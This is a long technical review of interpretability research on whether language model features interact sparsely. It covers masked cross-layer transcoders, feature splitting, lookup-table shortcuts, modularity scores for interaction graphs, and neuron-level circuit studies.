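Drori trained the system on 200 million tokens, with 16 active latents per token in each dictionary, and tried six strengths of the mask penalty. Reconstruction error fell as the median number of connections per latent rose. Drori then subtracted the error of ordinary dictionaries trained with the same settings, to isolate the error the new method added. Some of this added error remained even with every connection in place, because errors build up from layer to layer.

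A high error in this system therefore does not necessarily mean that the model needs more connections. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar problem in an image model, without any limit on connections. Replacing only the late MLPs with transcoders kept performance near the original, but replacing all the MLPs for all parts of the image made it worse.

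Many latents also died, meaning they never activated across about a million test tokens. Roughly as many died in the first pass as in ordinary dictionaries, so Drori suspected a basic fault in the training setup. Even more died in the second pass, which may be a result of limiting connections.

Later work suggests that most of these deaths are avoidable. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a much larger model. About 3 percent of latents died with their TopK method, compared with 41 percent with the more common JumpReLU method. They added a loss term that revives dead latents, a fix Drori had also proposed. Their best transcoder still left 27 percent of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, even though every layer read the model's real activations, so errors could not build up. They didn't limit connections, so this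 figure is a rough estimate of the error present before such a limit adds more.

Drori checked whether the connections made sense by looking at the strongest inputs to the first three live latents in each of four dictionaries. A latent for news about companies and countries received input from latents for words such as "business", for country names and for news outlets. A latent for biographies received input, over two steps, from latents for words such as "university" and "faculty". Other connections were harder to explain. A latent for two or three of something, as in "three apples", received input from a latent for a related but different concept, prefixes such as "multi-" and "twin-". A latent for tokens after "y" received input from one for tokens after words such as "digital" and "visual".

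The results did not change Drori's view of the approach much. The connections seemed fairly interpretable, but Drori doubted that they gave more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary dictionaries, and regretted not having checked. Drori expected obvious gains only for latents with fewer than about 20 connections, and some latents in these transcoders had more than a hundred.

### One "of" direction, 169 connections

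A latent in the third layer's attention autoencoder activates on capitalized words after "of". It had 169 incoming connections, from about 1 percent of the 16,384 latents in the four earlier dictionaries. Most of those latents seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. Drori concluded that the method had failed to find the single "of" direction that mattered for this computation.

This is an example of feature splitting, in which a dictionary replaces one broad latent with many narrow ones. Activation sparsity encourages splitting. Suppose the activation vector at each "of" is the sum of a direction for "of" and a direction for the context. A dictionary with a separate "of" latent for each context can rebuild the vector with one active latent, while a dictionary with a general "of" latent needs a second latent for the context, which uses another of the 16 places. But after splitting,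 a later latent that depends only on the "of" part has to connect to every narrow latent instead of one broad one. The mask penalty therefore favours the broad latent, but it evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent the splitting here.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives a simpler example, in which a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A dictionary can have a latent for each combination, with one active at a time, or a latent for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. Activation sparsity favours the combinations. If later layers use colour and shape separately, four later features (one for each colour and shape) need eight connections to the combinations but only four to the separate latents. A later feature that responds only to red squares needs one connection to the combinations but two to the separate latents.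 The activations alone don't show whether later layers use colour and shape separately or in combination.

One commenter objected that splitting "red" into "red square" and "red circle" loses nothing, because their effects together give the effect of "red". Someone on the Apollo Research side replied that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which also contain every feature in some combination. A dictionary is supposed to show the features without researchers having to study the later layers to put the pieces together.

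### When a network uses both "animal" and "elephant"

A later latent may connect to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of other animals. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of the local interaction basis, has argued that adding an "animal" latent to reduce these connections can fail because a network may use both the broad and the narrow features. A dictionary's latents have to add up to the activation vector. If the "elephant" latent already accounts for the whole vector, an "animal" latent adds part of it a second time. If training shrinks both to make the total right, neither latent has the value that the network uses.

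Bushnaq's example is a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits store facts about elephants. Others use size, whether the object is an animal, a house or an economy. Ignoring the small overlaps between different animals, the number of connections depends on the dictionary as follows:

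| Latents in the dictionary | Connections needed to read "elephant" | Connections needed to read "size" | Latents active for one animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 | up to 50 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 | up to 51 |

Activation sparsity clearly favours the dictionary of animals. If many circuits use size and few use particular animals, interaction sparsity favours the dictionary of attributes, so the two criteria conflict. If both kinds of circuit are common, no dictionary in the table gives every circuit few connections.

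The conflict is milder on single inputs. With a dictionary of animals, a circuit that uses size has active connections only to the animals in the text. The thousand connections matter for a graph that has to hold on all inputs, which Drori's fixed mask is supposed to provide.

The mask can't hide the duplicates in the third dictionary. If it keeps only the connection from "elephant", a later latent that reads "elephant" gets the correct value in the first pass, where it reads the real activations, but half that value in the second. Doubling the later latent's encoder direction doubles both values, so they still differ.

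Some readers replied that if an elephant is only a sum of attributes, the attributes are the model's real features and "elephant" is just a name for a combination of them. Bushnaq answered that the model has circuits for that combination, and that they would be very hard to recognize in a graph of attributes. Adding a separate component for each animal wouldn't remove the problem. Bushnaq expects such cases to be common in language models but called this a guess, and the example doesn't show how often they occur.

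### Nested dictionaries, supernodes and weights

Drori's first suggestion for reducing feature splitting was to use Matryoshka SAEs, which are nested dictionaries. A small first group of latents is trained to reconstruct the activations as well as it can alone, as is a larger group that includes the first, and so on. The first group has to learn broad features, and later latents can add details. This works well if "elephant" is the "animal" direction plus something specific to elephants, because a circuit that uses "animal" then needs one connection and a circuit that uses "elephant" needs two. It helps less in Bushnaq's example, where an elephant is a mixture of 50 attributes and not a narrower version of any one of them.

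Another option is to group the split latents into a supernode afterwards, as Anthropic does in its circuit graphs. The 169 inputs to Drori's latent might then become a single "of" node. Drori considered this less than ideal, though Anthropic has used it with success. Grouping changes only how the graph is drawn, so the number of connections between supernodes depends as much on the grouping as on the network. Grouping is easier to justify if the grouped latents also have similar effects on later latents.

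The third option is to split the network's weights instead of its activations. In Bushnaq's example, one piece of a weight matrix could read the "elephant" direction and another could read "size". The pieces must add up to the weights, but the directions they read don't have to add up to the activation vector, which avoids double counting.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether their weight decomposition also avoids splitting. They varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the 38,912 in their main experiment, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. The difference comes from the adversary used in training. If the method split a mechanism into many narrow copies, the adversary could leave some of the unneeded copies in place and distort the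 output.

This protection is only partial. When an adversary had 20 steps to find the most harmful combination of unneeded pieces, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. With 320 steps it was 40.2, so the predictions were useless. The accuracy advantage over transcoders also disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods for the same objective.

Anthropic has a related concern that transcoders would probably need an astronomical number of latents to capture all of a model's computation, because they represent a calculation such as addition as a lookup table. It has proposed replacing MLPs with a sparse mixture of linear transformations, which could represent a whole family of similar cases at once.

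### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder can also make a graph too simple. Researchers demonstrated this with a two-layer network whose weights they had set by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes what the two XORs need, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder they trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no second-layer latents at all. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs and wrote the second layer's answer directly. Ordinary transcoders, trained with one dictionary per layer, found both steps.

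The shortcut is attractive because sparsity constraints do little to discourage an active latent from writing to later layers. TopK counts the latent only once, however many layers it writes to. The usual penalty for JumpReLU transcoders depends on the combined length of all the latent's output directions, so writing to four layers with equal strength incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one at that strength.

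This is a serious problem for any method that rewards few connections. The lookup table has no connections between latents in different layers, so it gets a perfect score for interaction sparsity even though it leaves out a step the network performs. Drori's first forward pass doesn't rule this out, because the transcoder in the example also read the network's real activations.

There are signs of the same tendency in language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues let their transcoder divide its active latents unevenly among 36 layers, with an average of ten per layer. The third layer received 13.8, more than expected from its low error, and the last received 0.9. They give the same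 explanation, that an early latent can write to all later layers while counting as only one active latent. But the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received about as many as the third, so the shift towards early layers was modest.

The two kinds of transcoder can lead to different accounts of the same behaviour. When Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from a well-known software licence, ordinary transcoders show a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs combining with a feature for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder shows something closer to a memorized lookup. Suppressing the verb feature made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests that the model uses this feature. This is weaker evidence than the result from the hand-built network, because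 nobody knows Gemma's true circuit.

One proposed remedy is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts. Another is to penalize each latent's output to each layer separately. A commenter suggested testing the hand-built network on inputs other than true and false, where a lookup table should give different answers from the real computation. A connection limit would be more convincing if the resulting graph passed such tests.

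### Does sparse-to-sparse training limit connections?

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (November 2026), Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin make connections more concentrated without a mask. They train the latents at each layer to predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. They first train the dictionary at every layer to predict the next layer's ordinary activations. Then they work backwards from the last layer, training each dictionary to predict the latents of the next one, which is already finished. The method limits the number of active latents (to 32 per layer in the second stage) but does not cap or penalize the number of connections.

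Kaneko and colleagues measured the share of each latent's total absolute virtual weight that went to its five strongest connections in the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 54.5 percent for their method, compared with 34.4 percent for a cross-layer transcoder and 23.1 percent for an ordinary SAE. The share was far lower for a version with the same extra training but the old prediction target, so the gain comes from predicting latents.

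The 54.5 percent share for the five strongest connections is hard to interpret as a count of connections because it depends on the scale of the latents. Each dictionary has 20,480 latents in a space of 1,280 dimensions. If all the encoder directions in the next layer had the same length and covered the space evenly, the five strongest connections could account for at most 31 percent of the total. The higher share means that some encoder directions are much longer than others or that they are concentrated in part of the space. Either could raise the share without changing how many latents the network actually connects.

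Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the measure overlaps with what they train for, and rely more on tests that remove or strengthen latents. Removing the most active latents changed the model's output more than the same test did with most other dictionaries. They didn't remove connections, so it is unknown whether the five strongest alone would reproduce the next layer's latents.

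## Finding modules in interaction graphs

Even if a method found features with only five connections each to the next layer, a layer of 32,000 features would have 160,000 connections, too many to read one by one. Researchers therefore hope to divide interaction graphs into modules, which are groups of features that interact mostly with one another, and to study one module at a time. Sparse connections don't guarantee that a graph divides in this way.

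### Sparse graphs with and without modules

The table lists the connections in two graphs. Each graph has three layers, A, B and C, with four features per layer.

| Connections from | To, in the first graph | To, in the second graph |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | B1 and B2 | B1 and B2 |
| A3 and A4 | B3 and B4 | B3 and B4 |
| B1 | C1 and C2 | C1 and C3 |
| B2 | C1 and C2 | C2 and C4 |
| B3 | C3 and C4 | C1 and C3 |
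| B4 | C3 and C4 | C2 and C4 |

The graphs are equally sparse, each with 16 of the 32 possible connections. In both, every feature in A or B connects to two features in the next layer. In the first graph, features numbered 1 and 2 never interact with those numbered 3 and 4, so one can study the two halves separately. In the second, every feature in C depends on every feature in A. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing, has this pattern. Each step combines only pairs of numbers, but each output depends on all the inputs.

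A graph can also be modular without being sparse. If two equal blocks of features have every possible connection inside them and none between them, the graph divides perfectly into two modules but has half of all possible connections.

### The modularity score

The usual way to look for modules is to search for the division of the graph with the highest modularity score:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

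Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between features *i* and *j*, *k*ᵢ is the total strength of *i*'s connections, and *m* is the total strength of all connections in the graph. The factor *δ* is 1 if the two features are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The fraction *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m* is the expected strength between *i* and *j* in a null model, a random graph used for comparison in which each feature keeps its total connection strength. The resolution parameter *γ* is normally 1.

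In the first graph above, the two halves contain all the connections, but under the null model they would contain half on average, so *Q* = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The best equal split of the second graph keeps 12 of the 16 connections inside modules, for a score of 0.25. An uneven split into three modules reaches 0.29. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a graph has meaningful modules.

A higher *γ* favours smaller modules. At *γ* = 0.4, the best division of the second graph is a single module, while the first still splits into two. The right value is rarely obvious in advance. *ISBC* (2026) applies the score to a graph of 16 on-or-off text features with 43 connections. The graph has two modules at *γ* = 0.5, three between 0.75 and 1.25, and four at 1.5 and 2. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026), a study of Twitter, tried several values and settled on 2, partly because the resulting groups were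 easy to interpret.

Even a small graph has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, a fast approximate method. It moves features one at a time into whichever module raises *Q* the most, then splits up poorly connected modules. It then treats each resulting module as a single feature and repeats the process until *Q* stops rising. The result can depend on the random order of the moves.

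Sparse connections make this search less reliable. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026), which studies graphs of linked facts, notes that a feature with few connections has almost no effect on *Q*. A sparse graph can therefore have many divisions with nearly the best score, and these may differ even in which features they place in the largest modules. The second graph above has several three-way splits that score exactly 0.29, with no basis in the graph for choosing between them. Anyone who reports modules in a sparse graph should at least check that they stay the same across repeated runs.

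### A null model for layers

The standard null model assigns some expected connection to every pair of features, including pairs in the same layer or many layers apart. Such connections can't exist in an interaction graph that joins only adjacent layers, so using this null model can make the graph appear to have modules when it has none.

A network with ten layers of equal width, in which every feature connects equally strongly to every feature in the next layer, has no modules. But if we call the first five layers one module and the last five another, eight of the nine sets of connections between adjacent layers lie inside a module. Under the standard null model, the expected share is only half, so *Q* = 0.39.

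A layered null model avoids this problem by redistributing connections only between the same two layers. The expected strength between feature *j* in one layer and feature *i* in the next is then

$$\frac{k_i^{\text{in}}\,k_j^{\text{out}}}{m_l}$$

where *k*ᵢⁱⁿ is the total strength of the connections into *i*, *k*ⱼᵒᵘᵗ is the total for those out of *j*, and *m*ₗ is the total between the two layers. In the ten-layer example, this matches every actual connection, so the score for any division is zero.

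Bushnaq and colleagues write *Q* as a sum over adjacent layers but keep the standard expected strength. In a two-layer graph, this expected strength is half what the layered null model gives, so their formula yields *Q* = 0.25 even if all features are in one module.

### Why training might favour modules

Bushnaq and colleagues argue in their paper on degeneracy that trained networks are likely to be modular. They start from the prediction that training favours networks whose parameters can vary without changing the output, then ask when parameters can vary in two such ways at once.

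Suppose the loss depends on two parameters as *L* = *w*₁²*w*₂², and both are zero. Changing either parameter alone doesn't raise the loss, but changing both does. The settings with zero loss therefore form a cross, which is one-dimensional even though each of the two parameters can vary alone. If the loss didn't depend on either parameter, both could change at once, and the settings with zero loss would fill a plane.

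If two modules don't interact, changes that are harmless in each module alone are also harmless together, so the modules' freedoms add up, as in the plane. If the second module uses features from the first, some changes in the first also alter the second's inputs, so the freedoms can interfere, as in the cross. Other things being equal, a network with weakly interacting modules has more freedom, so training should be more likely to find it.

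Bushnaq and colleagues admit a gap in this argument. It covers only the freedoms inside the two modules, with the parameters that connect the modules held fixed. Those connecting parameters may also have freedoms, but the argument doesn't establish how many.

The gap could be large. If a layer has two modules, each with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, half of its 40,000 weights join different modules and must stay at zero. A network without modules might have more freedom in these weights, enough to make up for the freedom it loses elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that modular solutions might be rare, or might not perform well on real tasks. They know of no compelling reason why networks without modules would have an advantage, but they can't rule it out.

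### Why connections between modules add logarithmically

The argument also suggests measuring the interaction between two modules by the number of features in the first that the second uses, rather than by the number of connections. Each of these features is a constraint, because a change in the first module is sure to be harmless to the second only if it preserves that feature's value. A feature that affects ten features in the second module has ten connections but imposes only one constraint. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to use node connectivity, the smallest number of features one would have to remove to disconnect two modules.

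Node connectivity treats all features alike, but a feature with a weak effect on the other module should count for less. Suppose that a feature in the first module affects the second through a connection of strength *w*. If a change in the first module shifts the feature by *s*, and the loss is a squared error, the loss rises by about *w*²*s*². If *ε* is the largest rise one is willing to ignore, the shift must satisfy

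$$w^2 s^2 < \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |s| < \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w}$$

Suppose the feature could otherwise shift by up to 1, and let *ε* be 0.0001. A connection of strength 1 limits the shift to 0.01, or 1 percent of the original range. A connection of strength 0.1 leaves 10 percent. One of strength 0.01 leaves the whole range and can be ignored. Two connections of strength 0.1 from independent features leave 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, so together they count as much as one connection of strength 1.

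Because the remaining shares multiply, their logarithms add. The total interaction between two modules is therefore

$$\sum_i \log\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

where the sum includes only connections stronger than √*ε*. By this rule, many weak connections count for much more than their total strength suggests. Ten connections of strength 0.1 have the same total strength as one of strength 1 but count as much as five of them.

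The rule assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same amount of freedom if its connection had strength 1. Bushnaq and colleagues expect real constraints are rarely independent and offer the rule only as a rough starting guess. They also have no settled way to choose *ε*.

The rule also depends on how one measures freedom. The derivation above compares the range of parameters that remains at one value of *ε*. Bushnaq and colleagues formally define the effective number of parameters by how fast that range shrinks as *ε* falls. If the strengths stay fixed, the ranges for strengths 0.1 and 1 both shrink in proportion to √*ε*. By that definition, connections of strength 0.1 and 1 count equally, so two connections of strength 0.1 count twice as much as one of strength 1.

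### Modules in the local interaction basis

Node connectivity takes too much computation for a large graph, so Bushnaq and colleagues used *Q* instead in their experiments with the local interaction basis. To approximate the logarithmic rule, they replaced the strength *E* of each connection with log(*E*/*E*₀). Here *E*₀, a practical substitute for the √*ε* in the theory, is the strength of the weakest connection the network needs to stay accurate in edge ablation. *Q* still adds up connections, so a feature that affects ten features in another module counts ten times. They describe the analysis as a first proof of concept.

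The transformers that add numbers modulo 113 offer a good test. Their waves of different frequencies shouldn't interact much, so each module should contain the features for one frequency. In one model, the modules mostly separated its three most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But Bushnaq and colleagues had selected this model from five because it had the simplest graph, and had lowered *γ* from 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other four models were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the method doesn't work reliably.

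The team found no evidence of modules in either of its language models, but this doesn't show that language models have none. The features may have been wrong, as the team suspected, or *Q* may have been a poor substitute for node connectivity. There is also no list of known frequencies to check a language model's modules against.

### Modules in a network's weights

Earlier research looked for modules among neurons, using the absolute values of the weights as connection strengths. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) studied small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers trained each network, pruned its smallest weights until 90 percent of all weights were zero, and divided its neurons into four modules.

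They scored each division by its normalized cut, which is the sum of each module's share of connection strength that goes to other modules. Dividing by four gives the average share, which is lower for more modular networks. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times. The shuffled networks have the same layers, sparsity and weights as the original, so this null model avoids the problem with standard *Q* in deep networks.

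| Images | Dropout in training | Share leaving a module | Share in shuffled networks | Networks more modular than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | no | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | no | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | no | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

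Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the networks clearly more modular. The researchers had thought it might make them less modular by encouraging each neuron to rely on many others.

Most of these networks were more modular than chance, but the paper describes them as "still rather monolithic": 43 to 52 percent of the average module's connection strength linked it to other modules. In untrained networks the share was 58 to 61 percent, but sparsity alone accounts for much of that difference. For handwritten digits without dropout, shuffling the pruned weights raised the share by only about one percentage point.

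Modules in the weights needn't correspond to meaningful parts of a task either. The researchers trained ten networks without dropout to memorize random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. Each network was more modular than all its shuffles, and the average share of weight leaving a module was 47 percent, the same as for networks trained on clothing images. Networks that failed to learn random labels were mostly no more modular than their shuffles. Learning therefore seems to produce modules even when a task has no natural subtasks.

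In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which replaced the earlier paper, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) found stronger evidence that the task affects modularity. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version of the task, the digits came from random classes and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. In the other, the two digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit. Networks trained on the first version were more modular relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but not in absolute terms.

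Filan and colleagues also tested six large image classifiers trained by others, and each was more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Most of the networks they trained themselves on CIFAR-10 were no more modular than their shuffled versions unless training combined dropout with pruning.

A weight graph, like a graph of virtual weights, doesn't depend on any particular data but can't show which connections the network uses. Rescaling a neuron's weights can also change the graph without changing the network's function. If neurons are not the right features, dividing them into modules may mix unrelated computations.

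### Features that are active together

Another approach groups features that tend to be active together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this with sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For a single prompt, they took the five most active latents at each token and connected two latents in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. They then dropped latents that are active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text. Each group of latents that remained linked, directly or through others, formed a candidate module.

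For prompts about the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries, the researchers found separate groups for the country and for the type of fact. The strongest group for China was the same in prompts about its capital and its currency. Removing the country's group from a prompt about China's capital changed the most likely answer from "Beijing" to "Madrid". They then removed one group and amplified another, for example replacing China with Nigeria, and checked whether the model's answer matched the amplified group.

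| Task | Changing the country or word | Changing the type of question | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The good results for the first two tasks show that the groups have predictable effects on the output. But single groups weren't enough for translation and verbs, so Deng and colleagues combined several that seemed relevant and had strong effects, which means the modules in those tasks were partly the researchers' choice.

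The experiments also don't show that the latents within a group interact. If two latents are each active on only one token in a prompt, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. All the latents that respond only to "China" could therefore end up in one group without affecting one another. A feature that persists in the residual stream also correlates strongly with itself in the next layer. And like any filter based on joint activity, this method misses cases where one latent suppresses another. Testing the connections would require removing a latent and measuring the effect on the rest of its group and on the output.

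### Supernodes are not modules

Researchers who study attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to one output, also group features, but they do it to make the graphs easier to read. They combine features with similar roles into supernodes. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step, which people had done by hand. It compares which inputs affect each feature and how the feature affects the output, and groups features that are similar in both respects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also proposes an automatic grouping method.

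The features in a supernode need not interact with one another. For example, narrow latents for "of" in different contexts might make a good supernode but not a module, because they may not be connected to one another. A module might instead contain a chain of features with different roles, such as one for a city, one for its state and one for the state's capital.

Supernodes offer some evidence about which features are easier to organize. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automatic method to 100 graphs for prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Burlington is". The method placed 60 percent of transcoder latents in supernodes but only 22 percent of MLP neurons. For the Burlington prompt, it found a supernode for Vermont among the latents but not among the neurons. The paper suggests that many neurons don't represent a clean concept, which counts against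 using neurons as features, however sparse a basis they form.

### Training networks to be modular

If ordinary training doesn't produce clear modules, one can change the training. Filan and colleagues tried two ways. The first adds a penalty based on the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the weight graph. These eigenvalues are small if the graph is easy to divide. The second changes only the starting weights, by assigning neurons to random groups, then weakening the connections between groups and strengthening those within them. With four groups, for example, multiplying the connections between groups by 0.6 and those within groups by 2.2 keeps the average size of the weights the same. Both methods made small networks more modular with little loss of accuracy.

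*Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced a method that gives each neuron a position and penalizes long connections. It was inspired by the brain, where long connections take more resources. In an ordinary network, rearranging the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights, so training doesn't place neurons near the ones they work with. With the distance penalty, networks formed visible modules on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and added ways to find the modules and work out what each one does.

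Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, tested a more direct penalty, a loss term that discourages interaction between clusters, on image classifiers, small transformers for modular addition and language models. They found that the clusters in models trained without the penalty were highly enmeshed. According to automated interpretability tests, models trained with it were more modular and had smaller circuits that didn't overlap. Since the networks that memorized random labels were also modular, the tests of what each cluster does are more informative than the modularity itself.

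## Whether ordinarily trained networks have sparse interactions

People mostly want to understand networks that weren't trained to be modular. Saying that such a network has sparse interactions can mean that few interactions matter on any one input, that few matter over all inputs together, or that fewer matter than in a network with random weights. A network can meet one of these descriptions and fail the others. For example, few interactions might matter on each input but many over all inputs. Or an average token might involve 600 appreciable interactions in a trained network and 900 in a random one, which would be a real reduction but still leave too many for anyone to follow.

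### How few neurons one behaviour needs

Arora and colleagues provide some of the best evidence about single behaviours. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to rank the MLP neurons by their effect on this preference. They kept only the highest-ranked neurons, set the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

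Let *m*(*C*) be the model's preference for the right verb when only the neurons in circuit *C* are intact, *m*(*M*) its preference when all neurons are intact, and *m*(∅) its preference when none are. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the three preferences are 3.8, 4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. To check that the circuit includes everything important, Arora and colleagues also remove it, keep all the other neurons, and compute the same fraction, which is 0 for a perfect circuit.

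About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the circuit contains at most about 200 distinct neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752. Attention worked normally throughout, so these neurons are only part of the mechanism.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. One neuron typically adds something to nearly all 4,096 output coordinates, so it can take many coordinates to reproduce one neuron's effect. The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons but not with output coordinates. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs in both Llama and Gemma 2 2B. This shows that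 output coordinates were a poor baseline, but it doesn't show that neurons are 100 times sparser than learned features.

The count of 200 also depends on ranking the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients, and the effect of the ranking method varies by task. Arora and colleagues compared several methods on *MIB*, the benchmark for circuit searches, where the units are whole attention heads and MLPs. The scores below are the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

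| Task | RelP | Integrated gradients | Single gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Easier science questions | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Harder science questions | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

On the first two tasks, all three methods find good circuits. On the science questions, the same model looks much less sparse with integrated gradients than with RelP. Even the best method does worse on science questions than on arithmetic. Subject–verb agreement is a narrow grammatical task, so a count from it may be far too low for other behaviours.

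Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 percent of the combined scores of the five most likely answers. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

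These experiments show that some neurons have a clear role, but the researchers didn't test whether the 257 neurons could produce the answer without the rest. They also left out 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many token positions. A reader may learn little about Texas from such neurons, but if they affect many others, leaving them out makes the graph look sparser than the computation really is.

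### Few neurons can have many connections

A circuit of a few hundred neurons can still be densely connected. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for verb agreement, which form about half a million pairs in which one neuron could affect the other. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent. They describe this as 10 percent of the candidates, although it is 20 percent of half a million. Each neuron has an average of about 100 incoming connections if the count is right, or 50 if the percentage is right.

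Even this count may understate how many connections the model was using. As Arora and colleagues describe the test, they remove a neuron from the circuit once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections, and then set its activation to the average. A pruned connection between two remaining neurons would still carry its signal. If so, the result is better evidence about which neurons matter than about how many connections they need.

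Graphs built from transcoders have a similar structure. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90 percent of the nodes in a graph for one prompt while losing 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain. A graph with 400 nodes and 20,000 edges, for example, has an average of 50 incoming edges per node.

On one input, or on a set of very similar inputs, a small share of a model's units can account for much of its behaviour. The evidence that each of those units interacts with only a few others is much weaker.

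### What the neuron studies of late 2026 measured

In late 2026, several studies suggested that neurons are simpler than many researchers had thought. Most of them measured how many neurons are active or what each neuron does, which doesn't show how sparsely neurons connect.

The pruning experiment by Tigges and colleagues measures activations rather than interactions. It left 320 neurons per layer on each token, which still allows 320 × 320 = 102,400 possible connections between two layers. This number may grow with model size, because inneratom-ai found a twentyfold rise in neurons per token within the Gemma 3 family, which could mean up to 400 times as many pairs. Tigges and colleagues also trace the small circuits around individual neurons and sort them into modes. This comes closer to measuring interactions, but finding that a neuron has one main mode doesn't show how many inputs that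 mode uses.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Both results concern individual neurons, and a neuron with one clear job can still depend on hundreds of others. The results are therefore evidence that neurons are good candidates for features, but not that they interact sparsely.

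Shone and Dunlap measured effects on the model's output, which are closer to interactions than activations are. They switched neurons off and moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would make connections between distant layers easier to read, because a direction written in an early layer would have much the same meaning in a late one. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is readable, but it depends on more than a few connections.

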